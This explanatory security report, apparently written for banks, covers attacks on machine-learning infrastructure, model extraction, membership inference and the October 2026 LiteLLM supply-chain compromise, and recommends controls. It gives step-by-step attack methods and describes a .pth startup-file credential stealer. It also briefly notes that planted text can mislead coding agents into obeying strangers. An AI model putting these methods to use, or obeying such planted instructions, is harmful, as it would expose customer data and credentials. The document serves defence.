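In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported what it called the first known attack campaign against AI workloads in real use. The intruders had found Ray clusters that were open to the internet and accepted jobs from anyone. Oligo's follow-up report, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), puts the number of compromised servers in the thousands. The intruders mined cryptocurrency on them, stole passwords and keys, and copied data. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, also records the theft of computing power and the exposure of sensitive data.

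The follow-up describes a second campaign, by different people, which may have begun in September 2024 and which Oligo noticed in early November 2025. By then more than 200,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet (the report also gives a figure of 230,000), compared with a few thousand at the time of the first report. Oligo confirmed only some of these exposed servers as vulnerable or compromised, and others were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Oligo sells protection for such systems, but the warning in Ray's own documentation leaves little doubt about the cause.

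The second group used Ray's normal scheduling functions to spread its mining software to every node in a cluster. It kept processor use to about 60% to avoid attention, and Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use on machines where the miner was running. GitLab, the code-hosting site the group distributed its software from, removed its account on 5 November, but the group was operating from GitHub by 10 November. At a bank, the same access could have been enough to copy the loan records or replace a model file, which would be a bigger problem than the stolen processor time.

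Keeping the engine off the internet would have stopped these campaigns at the first step, but it isn't enough to protect against a different Ray flaw, disclosed in November 2025. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) explains that a malicious web page or advertisement could reach Ray through a developer's browser, including on nearby machines in an internal network. On 17 August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were using the flaw. Federal agencies had three days to patch Ray or stop running it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. CISA's confirmation came nine months after the flaw was disclosed, so a bank that had patched Ray within a normal period would have been safe.

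Experiment trackers mostly store results, but a flaw in one can expose cloud credentials. In August 2026, attackers began exploiting a flaw in MLflow, an open-source tracker with more than 60 million downloads a month, within hours of the flaw getting a catalogue number. MLflow's default server accepted certain requests without authentication. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports that outsiders could make the server contact internal addresses, including the cloud metadata service, and pass back the credentials it received. MLflow already had a protection against such requests, but MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* record indicates that it checked only the original address and not any redirects. There is no public count of victims.

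Notebook servers are an obvious target because they are designed to run commands. Marimo, an open-source Python notebook, had a terminal that did not check whether visitors had signed in. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) reported that the first attack came less than ten hours after the flaw was disclosed. SC Media's *Marimo vulnerability exploited within hours of disclosure* gives the exact time as 9 hours and 41 minutes, for an attack on a decoy.

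Sysdig later watched one person get from a Marimo notebook to another server in eight seconds. According to The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026), a cloud key on the notebook server opened a store of secrets, which held the login key for the second server. This system was probably a decoy too, because Sysdig mentions a trap that the intruder avoided, so the case is weak evidence of real losses. It is still good evidence of what an intruder can do with inherited permissions, because the notebook's account could read the secrets store even if the notebook itself contained nothing valuable.

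The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reported in November that suspected China-linked hackers had used AI agents to exploit a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images, and gain full control of a university server. No patched release existed at the time, so hospitals using the tool could only isolate it or switch it off.

The table lists the details an engine's owner needs to check their installation. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) is the source for the third Ray entry, a less serious flaw that affects availability.

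| Software and catalogue number | Weakness | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ray, CVE-2023-48022 | Accepts jobs without authentication | No patch; restrict the network and turn on the token available from 2.52.0 |
| Ray, CVE-2025-62593 | Web pages can reach Ray through a developer's browser | Version 2.52.0 |
| Ray, PYSEC-2026-2271 | Unauthenticated requests can delete jobs | Version 2.54.0 |
| MLflow, CVE-2026-64849 | Outsiders can make the server fetch internal addresses | Version 3.15.0 |
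| Marimo, CVE-2026-39987 | Terminal doesn't check sign-in | Version 0.23.0 |
| MONAI Label | Flaw that led to full control of a server | No patched release as of November 2026 |

### Whether Ray's missing authentication was a flaw

The first entry has no patch because Ray's maintainers dispute that it is a vulnerability. In their view, Ray is meant to run code, and users were responsible for keeping the cluster in a "strictly-controlled network environment". They fixed some related problems and published advice on safe configuration, but did not change this behaviour.

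Their position has some merit. A password inside Ray wouldn't have separated one team's jobs from another's, and a bank with good sign-in and network controls around the cluster didn't need a Ray password to keep outsiders out. Google Cloud also recommended putting the security controls for Ray outside the cluster.

But many users never built the protection the maintainers had assumed they would. The US National Vulnerability Database and other catalogues continued to list the weakness. In November 2025, Saglam (2025) conceded in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, written for Ray's developer Anyscale, that the old approach was "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments". Ray 2.52.0 added a token, a secret string that every request must include, but left it off by default. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, then listed that default as a separate flaw, with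 a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to Ray's release documentation, the token is on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61.

The critics seem to have been right, at least about default settings, and Ray's developers now largely agree with them. Whatever a bank thinks of the argument, it has to put the weakness on its own list of risks, because a scanner that looks only for missing updates may not report a problem that no update fixes.

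### The controls and what they cost

#### Individual sign-in

Each user should reach the notebooks, scheduler and tracker through the bank's normal sign-in, with a second factor such as a code from a phone. Ray's standard token can't replace this sign-in because, according to Ray's guide to the feature, every node and client of a cluster needs the same token. The token can keep strangers out, but it can't be used to identify which of 40 data scientists sent a request. The bank therefore needs a sign-in gateway that records who sent each request and is the only route to the cluster.

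Signing in takes a few seconds a day. Overnight scripts that use a colleague's saved password will cause more disruption, because each will fail until someone gives it a service account. Ray's token authentication also takes some preparation on clusters the bank manages itself, since a node can't join without the right token.

#### Separate roles

The permission to submit jobs should not include permission to change the engine.

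| Role | Permissions | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter | Run jobs on permitted datasets and see the results | Can't change shared software or other people's jobs |
| Configurer | Change standard software, job templates and schedules | Needs someone else to approve each change |
| Administrator | Manage nodes, accounts and network rules | Has no routine access to datasets and can't edit logs |

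Configurers can have more access than their role suggests, because someone who edits a job template can add code to every job that uses it, and so gains the permissions of everyone who submits one. Administrators are difficult to restrict completely, because a person who controls a node can usually access the data while the node is processing it. Zhang and colleagues make one engineering role responsible for managing machine-learning operations and another responsible for security testing and incident response. A bank that does the same has someone who can monitor the administrators without reporting to them.

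These controls make data scientists wait for approval. If a new graphics driver takes three weeks to approve, they will look for a way round the process, so the bank should set a target time for routine requests, perhaps one working day. A team of five may be too small to give each of the three roles to a different person, but one person can hold two of them as long as nobody approves their own changes.

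#### Short-lived credentials

Jobs should receive credentials when they start and lose them when they finish. For a six-hour training run, the engine can issue a credential that lasts 15 minutes and renew it until the job ends. Someone who finds that credential in an old notebook a month later won't be able to use it.

Ray's tokens don't expire, and a cluster uses the same one for as long as it exists. The simplest way to limit how long a token works is to use short-lived clusters. According to Saglam, the version of Ray for Kubernetes, a system for managing software containers, automatically creates a token for each cluster or job. If the bank deletes a cluster after one run, its token stops working.

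Credential expiry does little to stop a fast intruder. Fifteen minutes is more than 100 times as long as the person in the Marimo case needed. Limiting what a credential can access therefore matters more than limiting how long it lasts, and a notebook's account should not be able to read a general store of secrets. The main drawback of expiry for modelling is that a failed renewal can stop a long run, so jobs need to save their progress regularly.

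#### Separate projects

The credit, fraud and marketing teams should have separate projects, each with its own storage, service accounts and cluster. Ray's documentation recommends separate clusters for work that needs isolation, because Ray doesn't isolate jobs in the same cluster from each other or control what individual developers can do there. BestHub's *Securing Ray Clusters on Alibaba Cloud ACK* adds that each cluster should have a dedicated service account with only the permissions it needs.

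Separation can be expensive. If the three teams need 16, 12 and 8 GPUs at their busiest, permanent separate clusters would require 36, while a shared pool of 20 might be enough provided the busy periods rarely coincide. A sensible compromise is to create temporary clusters from a shared pool and wipe each node before another team uses it. Jobs then take a few minutes longer to start, which is a nuisance for short experiments but hardly noticeable in a six-hour run.

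#### No direct internet exposure

None of the engine's services should have a public address. Staff can connect through the bank's private network and the sign-in gateway. Some platforms automate part of this. Red Hat OpenShift AI 3.0, for example, applies network isolation, authentication and user access controls to every Ray cluster.

The browser flaw is a good reason to use Ray's token on internal networks and developers' own machines too. According to Ray's documentation, the token doesn't replace network controls. The inconvenience for data scientists is small. They can't check a run from a personal phone, and an outside consultant will need an account before seeing a dashboard.

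#### Outbound connections denied by default

A training job needs its dataset, an internal copy of the packages it uses, and somewhere to save the model, but it rarely needs internet access. The bank should block all outgoing connections except those to the few destinations each project requires. It should also block jobs from reaching the metadata service, or limit the credentials available there to the job's own.

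This would have interrupted the second Ray campaign even after the intruders got in, because they downloaded their software from outside and had to contact a mining service. The rule has to specify destinations, because the miners used the same port (a numbered channel for network traffic) as ordinary encrypted web traffic, and a rule that allowed everything on that port would have let them through. Allowing all of GitHub would also have left a gap, since the group used it to distribute software.

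The Swiss centre controls access more loosely. Schuppli and colleagues report that users have internet access, but a firewall monitors outgoing traffic and staff can cut off individual nodes or jobs. The centre bans web crawling and bulk downloads from sites that haven't agreed to them. This is reasonable for researchers who train models on public data, but a bank has far more to lose if two million customer records leak.

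This control probably disrupts modelling more than any other. Package installations fail, tutorials don't work, and each new data source needs a request. If the internal copy of the packages is out of date or requests take weeks, people may turn to personal cloud accounts.

#### Logs that users cannot alter

The engine should send its logs immediately to a separate system where neither submitters nor engine administrators can change or delete them. Each entry should record who submitted the job, the job's identity, the code version, the datasets it read, the node it ran on, its outgoing connections and the model file it produced. Without all of these details, an investigator may know that a model changed but not whose job changed it.

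The bank should also restrict who can read the logs. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that the intruders used error messages in Ray's job history to work out why their earlier attempts had failed. The bank should check the engine's dashboard against measurements from the machine itself or the cloud provider's bill, which would be harder for intruders to falsify. The dashboard showed idle GPUs while the miner was using them.

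Logging hardly slows modelling, but it creates another store of sensitive data. When a program fails on an unusual record, the error message may contain that customer's income or address. Data scientists have to learn not to print records to the logs, and the bank has to protect the logs as carefully as the data itself.

### AI coding agents

A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes code, runs it, reads the result and tries again. A data scientist might ask one to improve the loan-default model and find the next morning that it has submitted 200 training jobs. The bank has to decide whose permissions such jobs use and who is accountable for them.

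The easiest option is to let the agent use the data scientist's own account. This treats the agent as a tool, like a text editor, and makes it clear who is responsible. It works well enough if the person reads each command before it runs, but badly if the agent runs unattended overnight, because the agent can do everything the person can, including reading datasets unrelated to the task. The logs will also record the agent's jobs under the person's name. If one of those jobs copied customer records to the wrong folder, an investigator couldn't easily tell whether the person or the agent had done it.

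A single account for all agents is worse. If it can read all 12 datasets, any of the 40 data scientists can reach them by asking an agent, and the bank is back to 480 pairs of data scientist and dataset.

The better arrangement is to give each agent session its own identity, tied to the person who started it. The session should have only those of the person's permissions that the task requires. If someone with access to the loan and fraud datasets asks for help with the loan-default model, the agent should get access only to the loan dataset. Any jobs the agent submits, and any further agents it starts, should have the same permissions or fewer.

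Existing sign-in technology can support much of this. Under the OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange standard, a program can act for a user through impersonation, which makes it indistinguishable from the user, or through delegation, which uses a credential that can identify both the user and the program. The bank should use delegation and log both identities, along with the agent's software version, the instruction it received and the code it submitted. The person who started the session remains responsible for the work, just as they would be for a script they had left running.

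An agent also needs limits that a human user may not. It can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone looks, and text in a file or web page can mislead it into following a stranger's instructions. A session for the loan-default model might be limited to 50 jobs and 12 hours, with no right to change job templates, grant access or approve a release. The session should also end as soon as its owner loses access. Sometimes the agent will reach the job limit before finishing its work. The data scientist can then review the first 50 results before deciding whether to allow more.

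## Controlling who can copy or query a trained model

Every training run produces a model file. Someone who has the file can read its parameters and run it on their own computer as often as they like. Someone with query access can only submit an applicant's details and read the answer. The bank can withdraw query access in a minute, but it can't take back a copied file.

### What the file and the answers reveal

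How much a model file reveals about customers depends on the type of model. The loan model described earlier summarizes data on 1.4 million people in three parameters, so someone with the file could learn the lending rule but practically nothing about any one borrower.

A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which sorts borrowers through a series of yes/no questions. Popular software also stores how many training records of each outcome reached each endpoint, or leaf. A nearest-neighbour model scores an applicant by looking up the most similar past borrowers, so its file must contain their records. TabPFN, a recent general-purpose model for tables, also needs labelled past cases with each query. If the bank's rules for model files are looser than its rules for datasets, anyone who can download a nearest-neighbour or TabPFN model with its stored cases also gets customer data.

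A single answer from a model reveals much less than a copy of the model, but an attacker can learn more by collecting many answers. Each answer may include a decision, a probability and an explanation, all of which can help the attacker.

### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction means using a model's answers to build a copy of it. A dishonest broker could use the copy to practise evading the original model, or to test who was in the training data, without the bank seeing any further queries.

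For a simple model, extraction is school algebra. The loan model's score is z = −4 + 3 × (debt share) + 1.2 × (missed payments), and anyone can turn a probability p back into a score with z = ln(p/(1 − p)). An attacker who doesn't know the parameters sends three invented applicants:

- With no debt and no missed payments, the answer is 1.8%, so z = −4. This is the constant.
- With all income going to debt and no missed payments, the answer is 26.9%, so z = −1. The score has risen by 3, which is the parameter for debt.
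- With no debt and one missed payment, the answer is 5.7%, so z = −2.8. The score has risen by 1.2, which is the parameter for missed payments.

More complex models take more queries to copy. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied five types of model trained on tabular data, using at most 1,000 queries. Their attacker generates varied new cases from a few realistic ones. The attacker takes pairs of cases that the model classifies differently and repeatedly tests points between them to close in on where the answer changes. The attacker then makes more queries, changing one input at a time, and trains a copy on all the answers.

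On a dataset that matches growing conditions to 17 crops, the copy of a logistic regression agreed with the original on 91.6% of new cases. A cruder attack with the same query limit reached 38.9%. The method did worse on data made up of categories rather than measurements. On nursery-school applications, its copy of a nearest-neighbour model reached 71.0%, compared with 81.5% for an older attack. Loan data mixes both kinds of input, so a lender can't estimate its own risk from either figure. The attack was also easier because the service returned probabilities, the copy used the same type of model as the original, and similar data was available.

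Lenders often have to explain refusals, and these explanations could make their models easier to copy. Magara and colleagues tested two common explanation tools, LIME and SHAP. Knowing which inputs mattered most gave the attacker no advantage on average. LIME also reports a range for each input, such as a debt share between 30% and 45%, and these ranges improved some copies by up to 41 percentage points. But withholding the ranges gives little protection, because by default they are quartiles of the background data, which an attacker with similar data can calculate.

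Counterfactual explanations, which tell an applicant what change would have led to approval (for example, a debt share below 35%), are riskier. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) used them to make functionally exact copies of decision trees and groups of trees. Magara and colleagues object that this attack needs a service that finds the nearest such change within limits the attacker sets, and that real services rarely do this. A bank can avoid offering such a service by telling refused applicants the main reasons for the decision, rather than giving them an interactive tool that calculates the smallest change needed for approval.

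### Working out who was in the training data

Membership inference relies on a model being slightly more confident about records it has already seen. A strong attack works like this:

1. The attacker obtains a person's full record, including whether that person repaid.
2. They train many stand-in models on similar data, about half of them with this record and half without.
3. They note the probability each stand-in gives to the person's true outcome. Models that trained on the record tend to give higher probabilities, with less variation.
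4. They send the record to the bank's model and check which group the answer resembles.
5. They name the person as a member only if the evidence passes a threshold.

The threshold determines the true-positive rate, which is the share of real members the attacker detects, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of non-members the attacker wrongly identifies as members. An attacker who wants to be believed needs a very low false-positive rate.

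*Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) improved the fourth step by also comparing the record with other people's, since some people are easy to predict whether or not their records were in the training data. One test used gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Such models are common in credit scoring, but the test data was Purchase-100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attack detected 6% of members when the trees were three questions deep, 24% at five and 31% at seven.

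Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom were in the training data. Against the deepest trees, the attack would correctly identify about 310 of those 1,000 and wrongly identify about one person who was not in the data. Against the shallowest trees, it would correctly identify about 62.

These rates are probably too high for a typical loan model. The attacker could draw on data from the same source and knew how to reproduce the training method. Models with more classes are also known to be easier to attack, and a loan-default model has only two. The attack also takes a lot of computation. In a test on images, Niu and colleagues detected about 4.5% of members with 254 stand-in models but less than 1% with four. The bank's own data scientists are best placed to carry out the attack, but they can often look up the customer directly.

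The harm depends on what membership in the training data reveals about a person. Being in the loan-default dataset reveals that someone borrowed from this bank. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with HIV, membership reveals the diagnosis.

Such attackers learn almost nothing from some models. Allana, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles*, attacked random forests trained on data from 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan. Using 100 stand-in models, they did no better than guessing, even when the forest had no privacy protection. They attribute this to the random choice of the trees' questions during training.

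A less reassuring explanation is that the forests had learned almost nothing, and so had little to leak. They were right about 78% of the time, but only about 22% of the customers in this dataset defaulted, so a program that always predicted repayment would have done equally well. The attack did beat guessing on data about students dropping out, where the same kind of forest was about 87% accurate.

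### Rebuilding training records from the file

Reconstruction attacks try to recover the training records themselves. Random forests are vulnerable because their leaves store counts. If the leaf for people who missed a payment and have a debt share above 40% contains three defaulters and nobody who repaid, the attacker knows that the training data contains exactly three such people and that all three defaulted. Another tree sorts the same people by different questions. A program called a constraint solver then searches for a set of records that fits every count in every tree.

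Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues (2025) report in *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* that earlier work recovered nearly all the training data of ordinary forests this way. They attacked forests with random noise deliberately added to their counts, searching for the records most likely to have produced the noisy counts. Lower values of a parameter called ε (epsilon) mean more noise and stronger protection.

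One test used the Taiwanese card data, reduced to 22 yes/no attributes per customer. Random guessing got 26% of the attributes wrong. Against forests of ten trees, each three questions deep, the attack got 14% wrong at ε = 30, 17% at ε = 5 and 20% at ε = 1. At ε = 0.1 it got 35% wrong, which is worse than guessing, so the file did not help the attacker. However, forests with that much noise often predicted no better than a program that always gives the most common answer. Forests with only one tree also gave the attacker little or no advantage in most cases.

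Each forest in these tests was trained on only 100 records, far fewer than 1.4 million, and the search gets much harder as the number of records grows. The comparison with guessing also makes the attack look slightly more effective than it is. The guesses didn't account for which attributes are common, so an attacker could beat them by learning what typical customers look like, without learning anything about a particular customer.

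The results still suggest an easy precaution, removing exact counts from the file that goes into the lending system. Gorgé and colleagues note that auditors often need the counts, and that storing only each leaf's majority outcome can make predictions worse. The bank could store rounded proportions in the working file and keep the full version in a restricted archive.

### Controls on the file

#### Roles on the registry

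Most people who work with a model don't need its file. Loan officers need scores, managers need performance figures, and validators can usually test the model through an interface. The model registry should have separate permissions for seeing that a version exists, running it, downloading it and replacing it. Only the lending system's service account and a few engineers need to download the production model. If a person downloads it, the registry should notify the model's owner.

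These roles don't protect copies held elsewhere. The experiment tracker may hold 200 candidate models from the same quarter, all trained on the same customers, that reveal nearly as much about them as the selected model does. Backups and the lending server also hold copies. The roles also don't stop an engineer with download rights from misusing them, for example by hiding customer records in a model file before downloading it.

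#### Encryption and custody of keys

Encryption makes a stolen backup or storage disk useless to anyone without the key. BaFin points to Articles 6 and 7 of the delegated regulation, which require suitable encryption and key management. The key for the loan model should be in a separate service run by people who don't administer the model storage, because encryption adds little if one cloud administrator controls both.

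The lending system has to decrypt the model to run it. Anyone who controls the system's server can then copy the model from memory, and anyone who takes over its service account can request the decryption key. Encrypting the stored file also doesn't stop anyone from querying the model. A signature on the file can expose tampering but doesn't prevent copying.

### Controls on queries

#### Query limits

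A daily limit of 100 scores per account would hardly affect a loan officer who handles 40 applications a day. Someone using one account would need ten days to send the 1,000 queries that Magara and colleagues allowed their attacker, but could send them in a day with ten accounts. The bank should therefore also limit the daily total for each branch and for the model as a whole.

No practical query limit protects the three-parameter model, because an attacker can copy it with three queries. Limits also do very little against membership inference, because the attacker does most of the work on their own computers and may need only one answer from the model per person. BaFin recommends rate limits for a different purpose, to prevent floods of requests from disabling a system.

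A more effective control is to require every request to carry the number of a real loan application, and to let each application be rescored only a few times. An attacker inside the bank then has to create false applications, which leave more traces than test queries do. On the public website, identity checks have a similar effect.

#### Coarser answers

Rounding the probabilities a model returns does little to prevent extraction. If the bank rounds the three probabilities in the extraction example to 2%, 27% and 6%, the attacker calculates parameters of −3.9, 2.9 and 1.1 instead of −4, 3 and 1.2.

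Returning only "approve" or "refuse" slows extraction. With a 10% cut-off, the attacker can find the debt share at which the answer changes by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. This takes ten queries for people with no missed payments (the answer changes at about 60%) and ten more for people with one (about 20%). An attacker who knows the model is linear can therefore copy the whole lending rule in about 20 queries, but not the probabilities behind it.

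Coarser answers help more against membership inference. In *TabPATE*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) attacked TabPFN on five small datasets, including one about German loan applicants, to find out whether a person's record was among the labelled cases that the model consults. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack detected 9.9% of members when the model returned probabilities. It detected 1.4% when the model returned only the predicted class, little better than the 1% that guessing would achieve.

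That protection largely disappeared when the attacker could also add cases to the model's table. Detection rose to 29.7% with classes alone and to 75.4% with probabilities. A bank that hides its probabilities therefore still has to control who can add or relabel records.

Loan officers may reasonably want more than a yes or no from the model. Showing them three or four risk bands is a fair compromise, and validators can get exact probabilities through a separate interface.

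#### Monitoring query patterns

Extraction often leaves unusual query patterns in the logs. An attacker may send many queries about applicants who differ in only one field, or a series of debt shares that converges on a single value. BaFin suggests logging requests and relevant outputs, and using anomaly detection to find suspicious queries.

Ordinary work can resemble an attack. An officer who tries several loan amounts for one customer also changes one field at a time, so someone has to check the alerts against real applications. An attacker can spread queries over months and many accounts to avoid detection. Membership inference is even harder to spot, because the query may contain an ordinary person's real details. Even when monitoring works, the attacker already has the answers to the queries that triggered the alert.

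### Choosing less revealing settings

Banks can also reduce how much a model retains of its training data. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, ran membership inference attacks on decision trees, random forests and boosted trees across many hyperparameter combinations, mostly using medical data. The riskiest settings tended to be deep trees, many trees and leaves containing very few people. The ranking of settings was similar across datasets, so simple rules learned from one hospital dataset could identify the riskiest fifth of settings in the others with about 89% to 97% accuracy.

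Avoiding those settings usually reduced the model's accuracy only slightly. In one case, the best random forest's AUC fell by 0.005, while the attack's AUC fell by 0.13. (AUC is a standard accuracy measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The bank could exclude risky combinations of settings from its search before training starts, which would take almost no effort.

Preen and Smith also designed quick checks on the finished model, such as whether any leaf describes fewer than a minimum number of people. A failed check is good evidence of a problem, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable. The bank can use the checks to reject models early and run the compute-intensive attacks with 100 stand-ins only on those that pass.

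### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. It does this by adding random noise during training, for example to the counts in the leaves of a decision forest or to each update of a neural network's parameters.

Formally, take any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and any set U of possible models. A training process K is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

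P(K(D₁) is in U) ≤ e^ε × P(K(D₂) is in U) + δ

The number ε is called the privacy budget. The number δ is a small allowance for exceptions, often 0 or about one in 100,000.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let D₁ include a customer's record and D₂ leave it out, and let U be all the models that would lead an attacker to say "this customer was in the data". The probability on the left is then the attacker's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is the false-positive rate:

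true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

This holds for any attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and even if the attacker has the file. With δ = 0, it gives these limits:

| ε | Maximum detection at 0.1% false positives | Maximum detection at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.011% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.027% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.074% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 0.55% |
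| 8 | No limit (the formula gives 298%) | 30% |

With differential privacy at ε = 1, an attacker who accepts a 0.1% false-positive rate can detect at most about one in 370 members of the training set, but ε = 8 guarantees almost no protection.

A model with a weak guarantee may still resist the attacks people have tried. In tests on the German loan data, Wahdany and colleagues found that membership inference did little better than guessing even at ε = 10. This is useful evidence only about the attack they ran, and a better attack could reveal more without breaking the guarantee.

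Budgets also add up across training runs. If the bank retrains every quarter with ε = 1 and a customer stays in the data, that customer's guarantee weakens to ε = 4 after a year and ε = 8 after two. Customers with several loans may have several records, which weakens their protection further. A supplier who advertises "ε = 1" should say whether this covers one record or one person, and one training run or all of them.

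Differential privacy can greatly reduce accuracy. Wahdany and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for each outcome, so guessing between two outcomes scores 50%. Without differential privacy, TabPFN scored 76.7%. Their own method, which needs no public data, scored 71.2% at ε = 10 but only 55.6% at ε = 1. A neural network trained with DP-SGD, the standard method of adding noise during training, scored about 52% at both levels, barely better than guessing. These datasets had only 748 to 5,404 records. Hiding one person among 1.4 million takes less distortion, so the bank would probably lose less accuracy, but it would have to measure the loss on its own data.

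Differential privacy doesn't prevent model extraction, because an attacker can still query the model and use its answers to build a copy. It also doesn't protect the original records if someone steals them from storage. For an internal loan model, shallow trees and tight access controls are probably better first steps. Differential privacy is easier to justify when a hospital wants to publish a model, since the hospital can't control who gets the file.

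### When a model file is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about people who can be identified by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. If a model file meets that description, the bank needs a legal basis for keeping it, a retention period, and a way to handle requests for access or deletion. Theft of the file may also be a personal-data breach, which the bank must report within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put people at risk.

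In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Authorities decide case by case and expect documents that support the claim, including the results of tests against attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction.

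Hamburg's data-protection commissioner had taken a different view in a July 2024 discussion paper, arguing that large language models don't store personal data because they contain only fragments of text and mathematical relationships between them. Similar arguments apply to many loan models. Their parameters summarise a population, most attacks require the attacker to have the person's record already, and success rates are sometimes close to chance. If every model were personal data, a single deletion request could raise the question of whether the bank had to retrain its model.

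The opposing argument is that the law concerns what someone can find out, however the file stores the information. An attacker who confirms that a patient was in an HIV dataset has learned something about that patient, even if the file contains no names. Average success rates can also hide a few unusual people whose records are much easier to detect. France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, took a position closer to the EDPB's in its July 2025 guidance. It expects developers to analyse whether their models are anonymous and to test them where necessary.

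In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it. It depends on whether the holder can reasonably identify the people concerned. The case was about coded comments that an EU agency had passed to a consultancy, not an AI model, but the reasoning suggests that the same file could be personal data at the bank, which has the customer records and the key to the codes, and anonymous at a company that has neither. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar approach into the GDPR. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the change in February 2026, so the bank should check the current text before relying on it.

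The hypothetical bank's nearest-neighbour file contains customer records, so it is personal data in the bank's hands. The three-parameter regression is almost certainly anonymous, and a short note could explain why. Boosted trees and random forests are less clear-cut, and the bank should treat their files as personal data until its own tests indicate that they are anonymous. It should repeat those tests after retraining, because a change from three questions per tree to seven could change the result.

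## Admitting open-source packages and tools

The bank's access rules cover people and accounts it knows about. An open-source package contains code written by strangers, and that code runs under those same accounts. Modelling teams can't work without such packages, so the bank needs a procedure for deciding which packages and versions to admit, and for removing them.

### When a package can run its code

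A direct dependency is a package that the bank's own code uses by name. An indirect dependency is one that another package needs. The loan-default team might list 15 packages and end up with 150, including 135 that nobody on the team chose, because the 15 depend on other packages, which depend on others in turn.

An installer such as pip fetches a package and its dependencies, normally from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public repository for Python. Package authors often accept a range of versions for a dependency, such as "version 1.60 or later", and the installer usually picks the newest version that fits. Two installations a day apart can therefore contain different code, even if nobody at the bank changed anything.

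A package can run code at three points:

- During installation, if the package arrives as source code, because the installer runs the author's build script. A ready-built package, called a wheel, avoids this, since the installer only copies its files.
- Whenever Python starts. A file ending in .pth normally tells Python where else to look for code, but Python runs any line in it that begins with "import". Python also loads a file called sitecustomize.py if it finds one.
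- When a program imports the package, which means loading it in order to use it.

A Python package can include a startup file that runs every time Python starts in the environment where the package is installed, even if no one imports the package. If a data scientist installs such a package, decides against using it and leaves it in the environment used for a quarterly retraining job, the package's code gets that job's access to customer records.

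### The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets programs use language models from many companies through one interface. It stores the API keys for all their services, which makes it an attractive target for attackers.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) is the project's own account of the attack. On 27 May 2026, LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal system for running coding agents. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

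An attacker used it on 10 October. The agent system held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had all of the owner's permissions, so the attacker gained control of every repository. GitHub didn't require a second sign-in factor, because it treats such tokens as having already passed that check. The attacker then obtained two engineers' tokens by adding jobs to LiteLLM's build system that sent out its secrets.

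A release normally needed one engineer to start it and approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could publish, because it was releasing fixes more often than usual. The attacker first tried to get a change to the release system approved. When that failed, they used the owner's token to switch off the protection and pointed the system at a different repository. That repository's name differed from the real one by a hyphen (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*). The attacker then used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. The relaxed rule may not have mattered much, since Wang points out that an owner's token could have removed the approval requirement anyway.

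LiteLLM's own release system then built, signed and published version 1.107.0, so its signature and origin looked correct. The release was on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October. Infected container images, which are ready-to-run bundles of software, remained available until 14:20.

Singh (2026) analysed the release in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* and found that it placed three files in Python's package folder. The first, cook.pth, contained only the command "import cook", which ran the second, cook.py, every time Python started. This program collected cloud credentials, login keys for other servers, browser passwords and the keys stored in LiteLLM's database, then encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled the project's own. The third, sitecustomize.py, started a background process that repeated the theft every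 hour and could download more code. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, also describe the startup files and the remote loading of code.

Users downloaded the release about 49,000 times, according to figures from the cloud-security company Wiz reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, and less than three hours after PyPI withdrew the release, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to.

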